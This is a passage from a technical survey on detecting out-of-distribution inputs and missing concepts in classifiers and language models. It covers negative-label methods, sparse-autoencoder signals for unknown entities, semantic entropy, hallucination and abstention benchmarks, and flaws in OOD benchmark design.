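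Negative labels bring in more of that vocabulary. The detector also compares the image with names outside the known classes and computes the share that goes to the known ones:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(c_i / T) / ( Σ_known exp(c_i / T) + Σ_negative exp(c_j / T) )

If the negative labels are "teapot" and "bridge", each with a similarity of 0.15 to the fox, the score stays above 0.999 and the detector accepts the fox. Adding "fox" as a negative label, with a similarity of 0.29, lowers the score to 0.02.

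*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) takes its negative labels from a large database of words. It measures how far each word is from the known labels and typically keeps the 10,000 furthest. This avoids choosing a word like "puppy", which would make the detector reject ordinary dogs. But it could also exclude "fox", because the word is close in meaning to "dog", so the selection may discard the names that would help most with near OOD images. The method also assumes that the database contains names for almost all common concepts, which may be true, but it would not contain a name for a newly discovered insect.

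*Vision Also You Need* replaces the word database with a language model that also accepts images. The model generates names for possible outliers, using separate prompts for near and far ones. The designer doesn't have to compile a list, but the names are limited to what the model can generate.

### Teaching a model to match "no"

A sentence such as "This is not a dog" would remove the need to name every alternative. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper by Fort and colleagues that introduced zero-shot detection, tried putting "the opposite of" before each class name. The AUROC was 0.719 with CIFAR-10 as the known collection and CIFAR-100 as the new one, and 0.614 the other way round. This was better than guessing but no real improvement on using the class names alone. Captions seldom describe what is missing from a picture, which may be why CLIP had learned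 little about negation.

In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained "no" prompts that should match an image when the class is absent. With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, CLIPN beat seven other methods by at least 2.34 percentage points in AUROC and 11.64 in FPR95.

These methods require different things in advance:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the model must already represent |
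|---|---|---|
| Known labels only (MCM) | Names of the known classes | How well each known name fits an image |
| Negative labels | Known names and a database of other words | The new object, under one of those words or a similar one |
| Proposed outliers | Known names and a language model | The new object, under a name that the language model proposes |
| Learned "no" prompts | Known names and extra training pictures | The difference between the new object and each known class |

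CLIPN is the only method here designed to learn a general "none of these", but it still needs features that separate the new object from the known classes. Its poor results on new facial expressions suggest that training on captions does not always produce those features.

All four approaches also use the vector for a class name to represent images of that class. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) proves that the name's vector is generally not the best representative of the class among image vectors. The paper's method learns better representatives from the unlabelled images that arrive in use, guided by CLIP's provisional labels, and the paper reports state-of-the-art detection. However, if CLIP labels many foxes as dogs, the representative for dogs could move towards foxes.

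### A signal for unfamiliar names

Language models sometimes answer that they do not recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signal behind such answers in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between. To read the model's internal activity, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activity vector x as a sum of a few directions d_j from a large dictionary:

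x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

Most of the activations a_j are zero for any given input. For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues measured the activation at the end of the entity's name and calculated

s_j = (share of unknown entities with a_j > 0) − (share of known entities with a_j > 0)

They then scored each direction on all four types of entity and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for films and cities as well as players. The chosen direction was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A corresponding direction for known entities was active for Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The signals were clearest in the middle layers.

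A test on the titles of 283 songs released after the models were trained is more informative than one on misspelt names, which are an artificial kind of novelty. The unknown-entity directions were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity directions less often.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses the signal by adding a multiple of the unknown-entity direction to the model's internal activity. The smaller Gemma model, with about two billion parameters, then refused almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to that direction, refusals became much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist.

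The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's normal activity vectors, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Interventions this strong show that the unknown-entity direction can influence refusals, but how much it normally contributes is less certain. There was also evidence that the direction works by reducing attention to names. The parts of the network that move facts from a name to the answer normally attend less to unknown names, and adding the direction made them attend less to known names too.

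### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the model with a replacement that is easier to interpret, identified which of its features influenced others, and then altered those features in the original model.

In their account, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known entities and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of such a person. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball", because the features for Jordan activated the known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer"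 features.

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened these features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of the effects required strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they had found only part of the mechanism.

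The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

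A known name can suppress a warning about an unknown fact, just as the cat's familiar features hide the unfamiliar animal in the photograph of a fox beside a cat. In both cases the warning depends on a lack of familiar features, so anything familiar enough can cancel it, even if it is irrelevant to what the model does not know.

### A familiar name and an available concept

Under the working definition, the unknown-entity signal is itself a concept, because it separates cases and the model can use it. Its category is roughly "names about which this model can recall facts". Recalling facts about a name differs from having a concept for the subject of a question, and a model can do either without the other.

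The misspelled name "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity signal, although the model has plenty of information about Michael Jordan, whom the writer probably meant. If someone describes a new kind of insurance contract in ordinary words and asks which existing rules apply, the question contains no unfamiliar name to trigger the signal, even though the model may have no concept for that kind of contract. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the signal may be specific to recalling facts.

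They also looked for a signal that appears just before the model begins to answer and depends on the whole question. In an older Gemma model, the best direction separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. This direction is closer to a general sense of "unknown", but the test included only questions the model had tried to answer, and it measured factual errors.

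### Semantic entropy

Another way to look for missing knowledge is to ask a model the same question repeatedly, because its answers may vary if it is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a detector based on this idea in *Nature* in 2024. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), an explanation from their research group, OATML, points out that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error. The researchers therefore began by defining a narrower target, which they call confabulation, where a model gives arbitrary wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next.

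The method has four steps:

1. A program samples several answers to the same question.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other.
3. The program groups answers with the same meaning and adds up their probabilities. If those are not available, it can use the share of answers in each group.
4. It computes the entropy over the groups C:

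H = −Σ_C p(C) log p(C)

Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. If ten answers about Michael Jordan all mean basketball, the semantic entropy is zero, even if no two use the same words. Suppose ten answers about Michael Batkin give pickleball three times, tennis and hockey twice each, and golf, rugby and chess once each. The semantic entropy is then 1.70, and a detector with a threshold of 1 would raise an alarm.

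If all ten answers were pickleball, however, the semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for the correct answer about Jordan. Farquhar warns that the method does not catch mistakes that a model makes consistently (quoted in University of Oxford, 2024). An ensemble has the same problem when all its networks classify an aeroplane as a cat.

A model could easily make the same mistake about a made-up word every time. Asked to define "glaciolinguistics", it could combine the familiar parts of the word and consistently describe the study of language in icy regions. That consistency would not show that the model had a concept for an established field. Semantic entropy can also be high when the model lacks no concept, as when it is asked to name any French river and many answers are correct.

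### Questions that have no good answer

An internal signal is useful to a person only if it affects the model's answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions that a model should decline to answer or answer with qualifications, such as those with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models did little better. Further training to reason through problems made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training had emphasised.

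These results are for models current in mid-2025, and most of the questions do not test for a missing concept. If someone asks for a train's arrival time without naming the train, the model has a concept for every part of the question and lacks only a detail.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 comes closer to the problem of new arrangements. Its 100 senseless questions combine real technical terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that the 88 model configurations tested clearly objected to between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the range shows that models of the same period can perform very differently.

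In several model families, extra reasoning made models object less often. Arena suggests that training on solvable problems encourages a model to construct an answer when it should question the premise. The comparison may be biased because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both tested and one of the three models that graded the answers, though the score averages all three grades.

### Invented terms

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models recognise terms that refer to nothing. They invented 62,411 terms and names from parts of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used it to replace a word in "nuclear chemistry". They kept only terms with no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

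They asked some questions that left the term's existence open, such as whether "entermolecule chemistry" exists, and others that took it for granted, such as what it means. An answer counted as a hallucination unless the model abstained, for example by expressing doubt or presenting its explanation as a guess. The table gives hallucination rates for a subset of about 1,000 invented terms:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
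|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely said that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it explained more than a third of the terms when the question assumed they existed. So it had some usable information that the terms were unfamiliar, but often failed to use it. The difference may also be partly because a direct question invites a sceptical answer.

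Larger models did not reliably do better. The larger Llama model explained almost twice as many invented terms as the smaller one, and Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. Reasoning had mixed effects. On questions of meaning, GPT-OSS hallucinated more than most of the models without a reasoning mode, but less at its medium setting than at its low one. That comparison covers only completed answers, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before finishing.

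A low hallucination rate can also come from excessive caution, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. This is the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms.

Invented terms also differ from concepts that a model lacks, because they refer to nothing. A model should answer that an invented term probably does not exist, but that answer would be wrong for a real term coined last month. Jung and Gonen address this partly by comparing invented terms with rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented and rare terms had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common terms. However, rare terms do appear in some training data, so a test of new concepts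 would need real terms coined after training ended.

According to Jung and Gonen, web search helps in many cases because a search with no results gives the model a reason to abstain. This warning comes from the search engine, and it may not appear when a rare term returns a few results. Some hospitals and other sensitive settings also cannot allow outside searches.

Code offers a stricter test, because a programmer can often check whether something exists. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests for code that relied on impossible operations or on plausible things that do not exist. GPT-OSS 120B supported one fabrication with a quotation attributed to an Intel manual. In 18% of the hallucinations about plausible nonexistent things, models wrote ordinary working code and attached the invented name to it. Checking names against a software registry does not reveal this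 error. It resembles the error of the classifier that labelled dogs as trucks, because the model fits something unfamiliar to a familiar concept.

Models also invent names when the prompt doesn't supply one. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models mentioned software packages that do not exist. Rates ranged from 3.63% of mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model of 2024 had already reached 3.59%. But GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate as a share of all responses, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests.

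### Solving and signalling

A model that knows more has fewer occasions to admit ignorance, but it need not be better at admitting it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct:

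hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so by the same calculation it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three by net score.

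These questions have known answers, so the test measures missing facts more than missing concepts. Even so, the most accurate model was not the best at indicating the limits of its knowledge.

The same distinction applies to tests of unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A high score is evidence that a model can do this, perhaps by forming new concepts along the way. But the score doesn't measure whether the model gave any warning in the environments where it failed or, if it did, whether it gave warnings less often where it succeeded.

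A model's internal states may contain information about its limits that its answers leave out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, but that the models often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. For those models, part of the difficulty was turning this difference into a warning. If there is no such difference, as may happen when a new idea is described entirely in familiar words, training a model to abstain more often would also make it decline questions it could answer.

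## Methods that look for a missing concept directly

A detector may miss a single example of a new idea described in familiar words. If similar cases keep appearing, they may share a pattern that the available concepts don't predict, and that pattern is evidence of a missing concept.

Suppose the classifier for stream insects assigns forty specimens to one known species, but all forty have a dark band that the species normally lacks. A single banded specimen could be stained, but forty with the band in the same place suggest a category that the classifier doesn't have. The band has a regular structure, recurs across specimens, and isn't explained by the concept of the known species. Random noise in a photograph lacks such structure, and a torn leg is unlikely to recur in the same form. A smear on the camera lens would also be structured and recur, so this kind of evidence can show that the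 concepts are incomplete without showing that the missing one is a species.

### Explaining a detector by concepts

To find unexplained structure, a designer first needs to know what the present concepts do explain. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, work this out for detectors attached to an image classifier. They split the classifier at one layer and treat each concept as a direction c_i among the features there. An image's score for the concept is the inner product of its features with c_i. A small network then rebuilds the features from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the classifier and the detector run on the rebuilt version. If the detector behaves as before, the concepts account for its behaviour:

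completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.86, for example, has a completeness of 0.9.

The classifier covered 50 kinds of animal, and the new images were photographs of places. Measured above chance, concepts learned only to explain the classifier preserved about 98% of its accuracy but 67% of the energy score's performance. When Choi and colleagues also trained the concepts to reproduce the detector's scores, the figure for the energy score rose to between 94% and 97%, depending on the settings. So the concepts needed to classify animals left out much of the information the detector was using.

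The method can also show why a detector missed an outside image. The classifier labelled one photograph from the places collection as a collie, and the energy detector accepted it. The photograph did contain fur, and its score for "furry dog skin" was as high as that of ordinary collies. An operator can see from this score why the image passed, but the score would not have raised an alarm, because it was normal for a collie. The method also needs a collection of outside images to learn from, and its tests used scenes and textures, which are very different from animals.

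### Known concepts in unusual amounts

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the signal for unknown names. The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary provide a much longer list of candidate concepts. A detector can check whether the pattern of activations a_j over these directions is usual for the predicted class. It can also examine the residual, the part of the network's internal activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

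*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) took the first approach with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It listed the dictionary entries most active for each class, and the lists were almost entirely different from class to class. The transformer labelled some iNaturalist photographs of plants as plant pots. These photographs activated the plant-pot entries, but less strongly than real plant pots did, and barely activated the entries for rose hips.

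Their score compares proportions. If P_i is entry i's share of the image's activation over the class's main entries, and Q_i is its share for an average member of the class, the score is

Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

If a class's two activations usually have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, an image with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.22. An image with the usual shares scores zero, even if both activations are weak.

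Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare an input's activation patterns at several layers with the average patterns of its predicted class. Their method, SAID, averages the cosine similarities across the layers. On a vision transformer, it had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors. It did especially well on handwritten digits, at 0.986, but only tied with the best alternative on the near OOD classes of SSB-Hard.

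Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, change the network's activations instead of only reading them. For each class, they add up the 20 dictionary directions most active on its training images and scale the sum to length 1 to get a concept vector v. When the classifier predicts that class, their method, CAPS, adds βv to the last layer's activations and measures the change in the class's logit. The transformer normalises these activations before computing logits, so adding more of a direction that is already strong changes little.

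In the simplest case, v points the same way as the weights for the class. For a small β and activations of a given size, the change is then proportional to 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between v and the activations. This factor is 0.36 for an image with a cosine of 0.8 and 0.91 for one with 0.3, so the second looks more novel. CAPS is therefore sensitive to how much of the expected concept is missing, much like the maximum logit under the familiarity hypothesis.

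One test by Chhetri and colleagues comes close to using inputs that are normal by ordinary scores. The classifier was trained on retinal scans of healthy eyes and one disease, and the new scans showed two other conditions. MSP had an AUROC of 0.518, almost the same as guessing, while CAPS reached 0.937. But the new scans appeared normal only under scores based on probabilities. The energy score reached 0.838 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.902, so the features already contained a strong signal. On images of the digestive tract, CAPS did worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which the researchers attribute to having too few images to learn good concepts.

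Near OOD images may still contain the expected concepts. Shin and Kim (2026) report in *Don't Replace, Complement* that far OOD images largely fail to activate the features of their predicted class, but near OOD images activate them about as much as known images do. Their method, PLUS, checks whether those features appear in unusual combinations. It takes the 16 dictionary directions most active for the class and measures a Mahalanobis distance within the space they span, using a separate covariance matrix for each class. It then standardises this distance and adds half of it to the standardised score of an existing detector.

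The table compares these methods with the best ordinary detector in the same tests. The figure for PLUS is for its combination with Mahalanobis++.

| Method and new images | AUROC | FPR95 | Best ordinary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAID, SSB-Hard, vision transformer | 0.726 | 83.8% | 0.726 |
| SAID, SSB-Hard, ResNet-50 | 0.643 | 84.4% | 0.725 |
| PLUS, near OOD, vision transformer | 0.811 | 63.9% | 0.801 |
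| CAPS, retinal scans | 0.937 | 24.8% | 0.902 |
| CAPS, digestive tract | 0.796 | 55.4% | 0.841 |
| CAPS, tissue samples | 0.953 | 23.2% | 0.947 |

PLUS improved near OOD detection for all 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tried, on all seven networks. It also improved all 714 of their combinations of two existing detectors, so it adds information that those combinations lack. The gain over the best single detector was only about 0.01 or less. A stricter test would count how many new images PLUS catches among those that ordinary detectors accept.

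The PLUS score also depends only on its 16 directions. It can detect a strange mixture of known concepts, but an animal with all the usual features of a cat in the usual proportions and something else as well would still score as normal, and the addition would have to show up in the residual.

### What the dictionary leaves over

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the residual with the activation pattern. If r is the residual, s its median squared length on the training data, and p_j the share of training cases in which entry j is active, their score is

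F(x) = ‖r‖² / s + Σ_j a_j log((1 − p_j) / p_j)

An entry that is active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one active in one case in a thousand adds 6.9 per unit of activation. If every activation were 0 or 1 and the entries were independent, the sum would equal, up to a constant, the number of nats needed to list the active entries. The score therefore roughly measures how long a description of the input must be if it uses only the dictionary's concepts.

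One test of the idea used a small language model trained on children's stories without typos. When every word contained a typo, the model's activations used nearly 30% more dictionary entries than for clean text. Typos leave the intended meaning unchanged, so this is a covariate shift and provides little evidence about missing concepts. But it does show a problem for methods that use only the residual, because a dictionary can describe unfamiliar input by combining many existing entries. The better this works, the less remains in the residual.

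Residuals are also common on ordinary text. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied dictionaries for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. A linear function of the activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the dictionary. This suggests the dictionaries were missing whole groups of directions that the models represent. The rest of the residual seemed to contain fewer such directions, and new dictionaries trained on it had less interpretable entries.

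Larger dictionaries mostly had large residuals on the same passages as smaller dictionaries. A detector that flagged every large residual would therefore keep flagging certain kinds of familiar text. To avoid this, the designer would need to know the usual residual size for those kinds of text.

A residual can also arise when the network has the concept but the dictionary represents it poorly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares a dictionary trained on clinical text with a general one for the same Gemma model. The clinical dictionary left a smaller residual on clinical text, and less of that residual was linearly predictable. Because the network was the same, the general dictionary's extra residual came from concepts in the network that the dictionary lacked.

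Structure that recurs in a residual can be turned into new dictionary entries. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second dictionary on what the first one fails to reconstruct in a chosen field, such as chemistry. The method needs a lot of text. When the second dictionary was trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, adding it could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. Past 200 million tokens, this loss fell below 1% and the new entries became more distinct. A person chose the field beforehand, so the method filled a gap that someone already suspected.

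A residual of this kind is calculated from the network's activations, so it can't reveal a difference that the network never encoded or that training removed, only one that the network represents but nobody has named. If angry and neutral faces produce the same activations, they produce the same residual, however good the dictionary is.

A designer could instead try to rebuild the original photograph from the features and examine what is missing. The missing part might include the angry expression, but it would also include the lighting, the background and everything else the network rightly discarded. The designer could not tell from one photograph which of these mattered.

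### Interesting content that nothing recognises

Dietterich and Guyer propose another way to use information from outside the classifier. A detector of interesting content would mark the parts of an image that probably contain an object, without having to identify the object. A second step would count how many of the classifier's features each part activates. If a marked part activates fewer features than expected, it may contain something new.

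In a photograph of a teapot beside a cat, the cat keeps the maximum logit high for the whole image. The proposed detector would mark the teapot separately, find few familiar features there and raise an alarm. A fox beside the cat would be harder to detect. The detector might mark it as interesting, but the fox's fur, whiskers and pointed ears would activate as many features as expected. Dietterich and Guyer suggested this approach in 2022 as a direction for research and reported no experiments on it.

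The program that performs the first step also needs its own training. If it learned from photographs of animals which things are interesting, it might not mark an unfamiliar machine. The proposal works best if this program and the classifier learned from different data, because they are then less likely to miss the same things.

### Hypotheses that agree on the training data

Sometimes a classifier has the right labels but attaches them to the wrong concept. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both get every photograph right. The training data do not determine which concept "cow" refers to, and the two classifiers disagree only on photographs such as one of a cow in the desert.

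Their method, DivDis, finds such alternatives and then chooses between them:

1. The designer supplies labelled training photographs and an unlabelled collection from the setting where the classifier will work.
2. A network with one shared set of features learns two or more classifiers, called heads. Each has to predict the training labels correctly, but their predictions on the unlabelled photographs should be independent of each other.
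3. The program ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree about them.
4. A person labels a few photographs at the top of the list, and the program keeps the head that gets most of these right.

The training loss is

Σ_i CE_i + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL( p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y) )

The cross-entropy CE_i is computed on the labelled photographs. The mutual information I is computed on the unlabelled ones and is zero when the predictions ŷ_i and ŷ_j are independent. The last term discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled photograph the same label.

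Rewarding independence works better than rewarding disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled collection has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Two heads that both recognise animals share 1 bit of information. If one head reversed all its answers on this collection, the two would disagree about every photograph but still share 1 bit, because both would depend on the animal. A head for animals and a head for backgrounds share 0 bits, so this pair has a lower loss.

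DivDis improved accuracy for the worst-performing group of images by over 15% on Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background usually matches the kind of bird. Lee and colleagues also tested cases where a misleading feature matched the label in every training example. In those cases, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. An ordinary ensemble is less likely to find both the misleading feature and the intended one, because all of its networks may learn whichever is easier.

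Disagreement between such heads could warn of a new input when ordinary scores look normal. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may confidently label the cow in the desert a camel. A head that relies on the animal would give a different label, even if both heads were confident. However, Lee and colleagues mainly measured accuracy after choosing a head, so their results do not show how many new inputs such a warning would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

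The warning would also have limits. If the unlabelled collection contained no cows on sand or camels on grass, training would not push the heads to learn different concepts. The heads can use both animals and backgrounds only if the shared features represent them. Every head also has the same labels, so both may classify a zebra on grass as a cow.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the wider problem of extending a concept from the setting where a system learned it to settings where its usual signs no longer occur together. For example, a system trained on photographs of cows on grass could extend "cow" to large animals with horns or to anything on grass. One labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would settle which extension is correct, whereas more photographs of cows on grass would not.

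### Evidence from many cases

A program can search a collection of inputs for categories that its existing labels don't cover. In generalised category discovery, which Vaze and colleagues defined in 2022, the program receives labelled images of known classes and an unlabelled collection that mixes known and new classes. It has to sort all the unlabelled images into groups, some of which match the known classes.

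One approach computes image features with a pre-trained network and groups the images by the distance between their features, keeping labelled images in their own classes. This can reveal a group of similar images that a classifier would have spread over several known labels. The method still depends on the features separating the new classes.

Grouping alone doesn't show that a new category is justified. Splitting a group nearly always brings its members closer to their new centres, even if the split is arbitrary, so the program needs a reason to stop. The total description length provides one. It adds the bits needed to describe the concepts to the bits needed to describe the cases with their help:

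total length = L(concepts) + L(cases, given the concepts)

A new concept is worth adding if it shortens the total description. Suppose the concept takes 500 bits to describe and saves 12 bits on each case it covers. With n cases, the net saving is 12n − 500 bits, which is a loss of 488 bits for one case and first becomes positive at 42 cases. A single case is enough only if it saves more than 500 bits by itself, as the vector of alternating signs would.

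These figures are invented but plausible. A description that lists 30 of a network's 2,048 features, with 11 bits to name each and 6 bits for its value, takes 510 bits. If the features are Gaussian and a new species differs from a known one by δ standard deviations in one direction, giving the new species its own mean saves δ²/2 nats per case on average. A saving of 12 bits per case therefore corresponds to a difference of about 4.1 standard deviations.

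A Mahalanobis distance over all 2,048 features would barely reflect this difference in a single specimen. But a few dozen specimens that differ in the same direction can together justify a new category, even if each one looks ordinary on its own.

Chance is also easy to rule out, because the 2^−k limit on randomness deficiency applies to a net saving of k bits. The net saving at the 42nd case is 4 bits, which could happen by chance at most once in 16 times. At the 43rd it is 16 bits, and the limit drops to one in 65,536. A smear on the lens would also pass this test, because it produces a real pattern that the existing concepts leave out.

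The calculation so far omits the cost of recording which inputs belong to the new category. If a share f of all inputs belong to it, this costs

[ −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f) ] / f

bits per member. Subtracting this from the saving of 12 bits changes the result considerably:

| Share of inputs in the new category | Cost of marking each member | Remaining saving per member | Members needed | Total inputs needed |
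|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 bits | 7.3 bits | 69 | 690 |
| 1% | 8.1 bits | 3.9 bits | 128 | 12,800 |
| 0.1% | 11.4 bits | 0.6 bits | 845 | 845,000 |

A common new species would soon justify its own category, but a rare one could go undetected for years. In both cases, the first specimen would be misidentified. The approach is therefore better suited to revising a survey of stream insects than to guiding a car that has to react to the first strange object on the road.

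The program also has to search a vast number of candidates for the new concept, and the 500 bits do not include the computing time this takes. If the new species has the same features as a known one, no concept defined on those features will save any bits.

### Concepts that one player has and another lacks

A missing concept is easier to study when another person or system already has it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself without human supervision. They focused on concepts that appeared to go beyond human knowledge and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these concepts and got better at solving the positions.

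A chess position can contain nothing but familiar pieces in legal places and still require an idea that a grandmaster lacks. An unusual-looking board is therefore unnecessary for this kind of test. The experimenter measures how well a player solves positions that depend on the concept, teaches the concept through examples, and measures again:

gain = share solved after teaching − share solved before

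The gain is evidence that the player lacked something usable at first and learned it from the examples. However, the study had only four players, and practice with difficult positions could raise scores without teaching a particular concept. A comparison group that studied equally difficult but unrelated positions would help separate the two explanations. Testing the players on new positions that require the same idea would also help, since they might remember individual solutions.

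An experimenter could do the same with two networks. If a network that confuses foxes with cats learns to separate them from a handful of labelled examples without changing its features, those features already contained the difference. If it has to change its features and see thousands of examples, its original features probably did not contain the difference. This test resembles Garrepalli's comparison of probes on features learned with and without the novel classes, and it also requires someone who can already tell foxes from cats to supply the examples.

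## What benchmarks measure and what a score is worth in use

Testing whether a model lacks a concept requires examples from someone who has that concept. Most OOD benchmarks get their examples with less effort, by taking a second dataset and counting every image in it as new. For example, a researcher trains a classifier on ImageNet, then treats ImageNet's test images as ID and photographs from several other collections as OOD. Researchers compute the detector's AUROC for each collection, and papers usually report the average. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the OpenOOD project standardised this kind of test.

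Two image collections gathered by different people differ in cameras, cropping and compression as well as in the objects they show. If all the ImageNet photographs were sharp and all those in the second collection were slightly blurred, a detector that measured only blur would have an AUROC near 1, but it would also accept every sharp photograph of an unknown animal.

Ahmed and Courville (2019) suspected that the field was only getting better at telling datasets apart, and showed that trivial methods do reasonably well on the usual benchmarks. They also noticed that TinyImageNet, a common source of "new" images for CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes.

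One recommended test holds out one class at a time. With ten classes, a researcher trains ten classifiers on nine classes each and tests each one on the class it never saw. The known and new images then come from the same collection, so differences in style are much less help in telling them apart. Using every class in turn also reduces the risk that one lucky split favours a particular method. A harder version uses small groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider.

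### Known objects among the new images

A benchmark can also mislabel images of known classes as new. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the main collections that researchers used as OOD data for ImageNet. In some collections, more than half of the inspected images showed an ImageNet class.

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in the Places collection and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the label is new but the picture contains something known, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

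The table lists these shares alongside a result from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, which tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The last column gives the FPR95 of the best detector for each collection.

| Collection | Images showing a known class | Images accepted as known |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
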